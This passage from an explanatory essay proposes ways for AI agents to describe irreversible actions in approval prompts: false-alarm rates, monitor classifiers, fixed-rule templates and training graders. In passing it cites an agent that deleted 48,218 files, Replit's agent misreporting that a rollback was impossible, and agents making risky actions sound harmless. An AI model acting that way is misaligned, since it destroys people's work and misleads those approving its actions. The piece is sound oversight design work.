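The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but also loses ten real detections. That is probably worthwhile for a flag that people have to read, but it might not be for a backup that the software makes automatically, because an unnecessary backup uses few resources and doesn't annoy anyone.

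People will stop reading the flags if 495 false alarms accompany the 90 permanent losses caught. Reading the false alarms would take only about 83 minutes at ten seconds each, or less than a minute for every real case. But someone who has found the last six flags to be mistaken will expect the seventh to be mistaken too, and will get used to ignoring them. False alarms can also do direct harm, as Replit's agent nearly did by wrongly reporting that a rollback was impossible.

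A developer can improve these figures by using the same checker on fewer actions. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 actions only read data, and a simple rule exempts them. The checker now examines 1,900 harmless actions instead of 9,900 and raises 95 false alarms. Nearly half of its flags (90 of 185) are right, although its error rates haven't changed. The rule couldn't exempt reads that can disclose information.

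### Who should write the description

The facts still have to be put into a sentence. The acting model, a second model or a fixed program could do this, and each has an advantage the others lack.

The acting model has the most information about the task, including Martin's request, the contents of the folder it looked in and Priya's name on some of the files. It can also report what it didn't check, which may be impossible to work out from the tool call. But its summary describes the action as it understands it, and that understanding may be wrong. The agent that deleted 48,218 files would have written that it was clearing out an old copy, because that was its understanding of the task. Training may also have rewarded the model for confident reports.

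A second model has no task to finish, so it has less reason to make the action sound harmless. If it has the log and a list of questions, it can check the agent's account against the log, as FaithDetector does with work reports. Anthropic has some evidence that independence helps. When its classifier could read the agent's messages and the tools' output, it did worse on the cases where agents had overstepped.

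A classifier can often block a dangerous command without knowing what the tools returned, but a model that has to tell Martin about Priya needs to see who owns the files. To find out, it would have to read material that Anthropic deliberately withholds from its classifier. A reasonable compromise is to have ordinary software look up a few specific facts, such as the number of files and their owners, and give the second model only those. Anthropic already does something like this with Git's list of unsaved changes, and the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger also works from its own record rather than the agent's account.

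Fixed rules are the most dependable method where they apply. A program that follows them, like a cryptocurrency wallet that uses templates, will give the same warning on the fortieth prompt as on the first, and nothing the agent says will change the wording. If the program can also look things up, it can add that the action affects 214 files and that 38 of them belong to someone else. But rules cover only the tools and settings that someone anticipated. They are little use for a script the agent wrote a minute ago, and they won't show that one of the 214 files is the only copy of a contract.

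The best arrangement is probably a combination in which each part does what it is good at. For Martin's folder, a program could write the first two sentences of the prompt, and the agent could add the rest:

"This would permanently delete the folder 'Old drafts', which contains 214 files, 38 of them owned by Priya. Nobody could restore them. You asked me to tidy the drive, and these looked out of date. I haven't asked Priya, and a client link points to one of the files."

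The program's sentences come first so that the agent's text can't obscure them. A second model could then check the agent's sentences against the log and hold back the prompt if it found an error. When the program couldn't establish a fact, it would have to mark the fact as unknown instead of leaving the line out.

This is only a proposal. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the three kinds of writer described the same actions and real users decided what to allow. The combination would also be slower and more expensive than a single sentence from the agent, so it makes most sense for the few actions that are hard to undo.

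### Training a model to describe consequences

No published work appears to train a model specifically to state an action's permanence, scope and effects on other people. The closest attempts train models to preserve the user's work, ask before certain actions, or admit to breaking an instruction.

The training looks feasible because in a simulated office the developer knows the right answer. The developer could run the same request to delete a folder on drives with and without nightly backups, with two files in the folder or two hundred, and with or without a colleague's work among them. A grader would have the facts for each case and could check whether the description included them. This would avoid the weakness of graders that must spot omissions from the text alone. The grader could also deduct points for warnings about harmless actions, and give credit for "I don't know whether this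 drive has backups" when the agent had no way to find out.

Training on a balanced set of examples can make a model overconfident when it flags irreversible actions. Developers often balance their examples, so half of the training cases might involve an irreversible action. Suppose the model learns to notice a sign that appears in 90% of irreversible actions and 5% of harmless ones. In the balanced training set, an action with that sign is irreversible about 95% of the time, so the model would be right to write "This can't be undone" with confidence. In real work where only one action in a hundred is irreversible, an action with the same sign is irreversible about 15% of the time. A model that remained as confident as it was in training would flag 585 of every 10,000 actions, and most of those flags would be wrong. The developer would have to adjust for how rare irreversible actions are in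 practice, or teach the agent to look for better evidence, such as a drive's backup settings, before it writes the warning.
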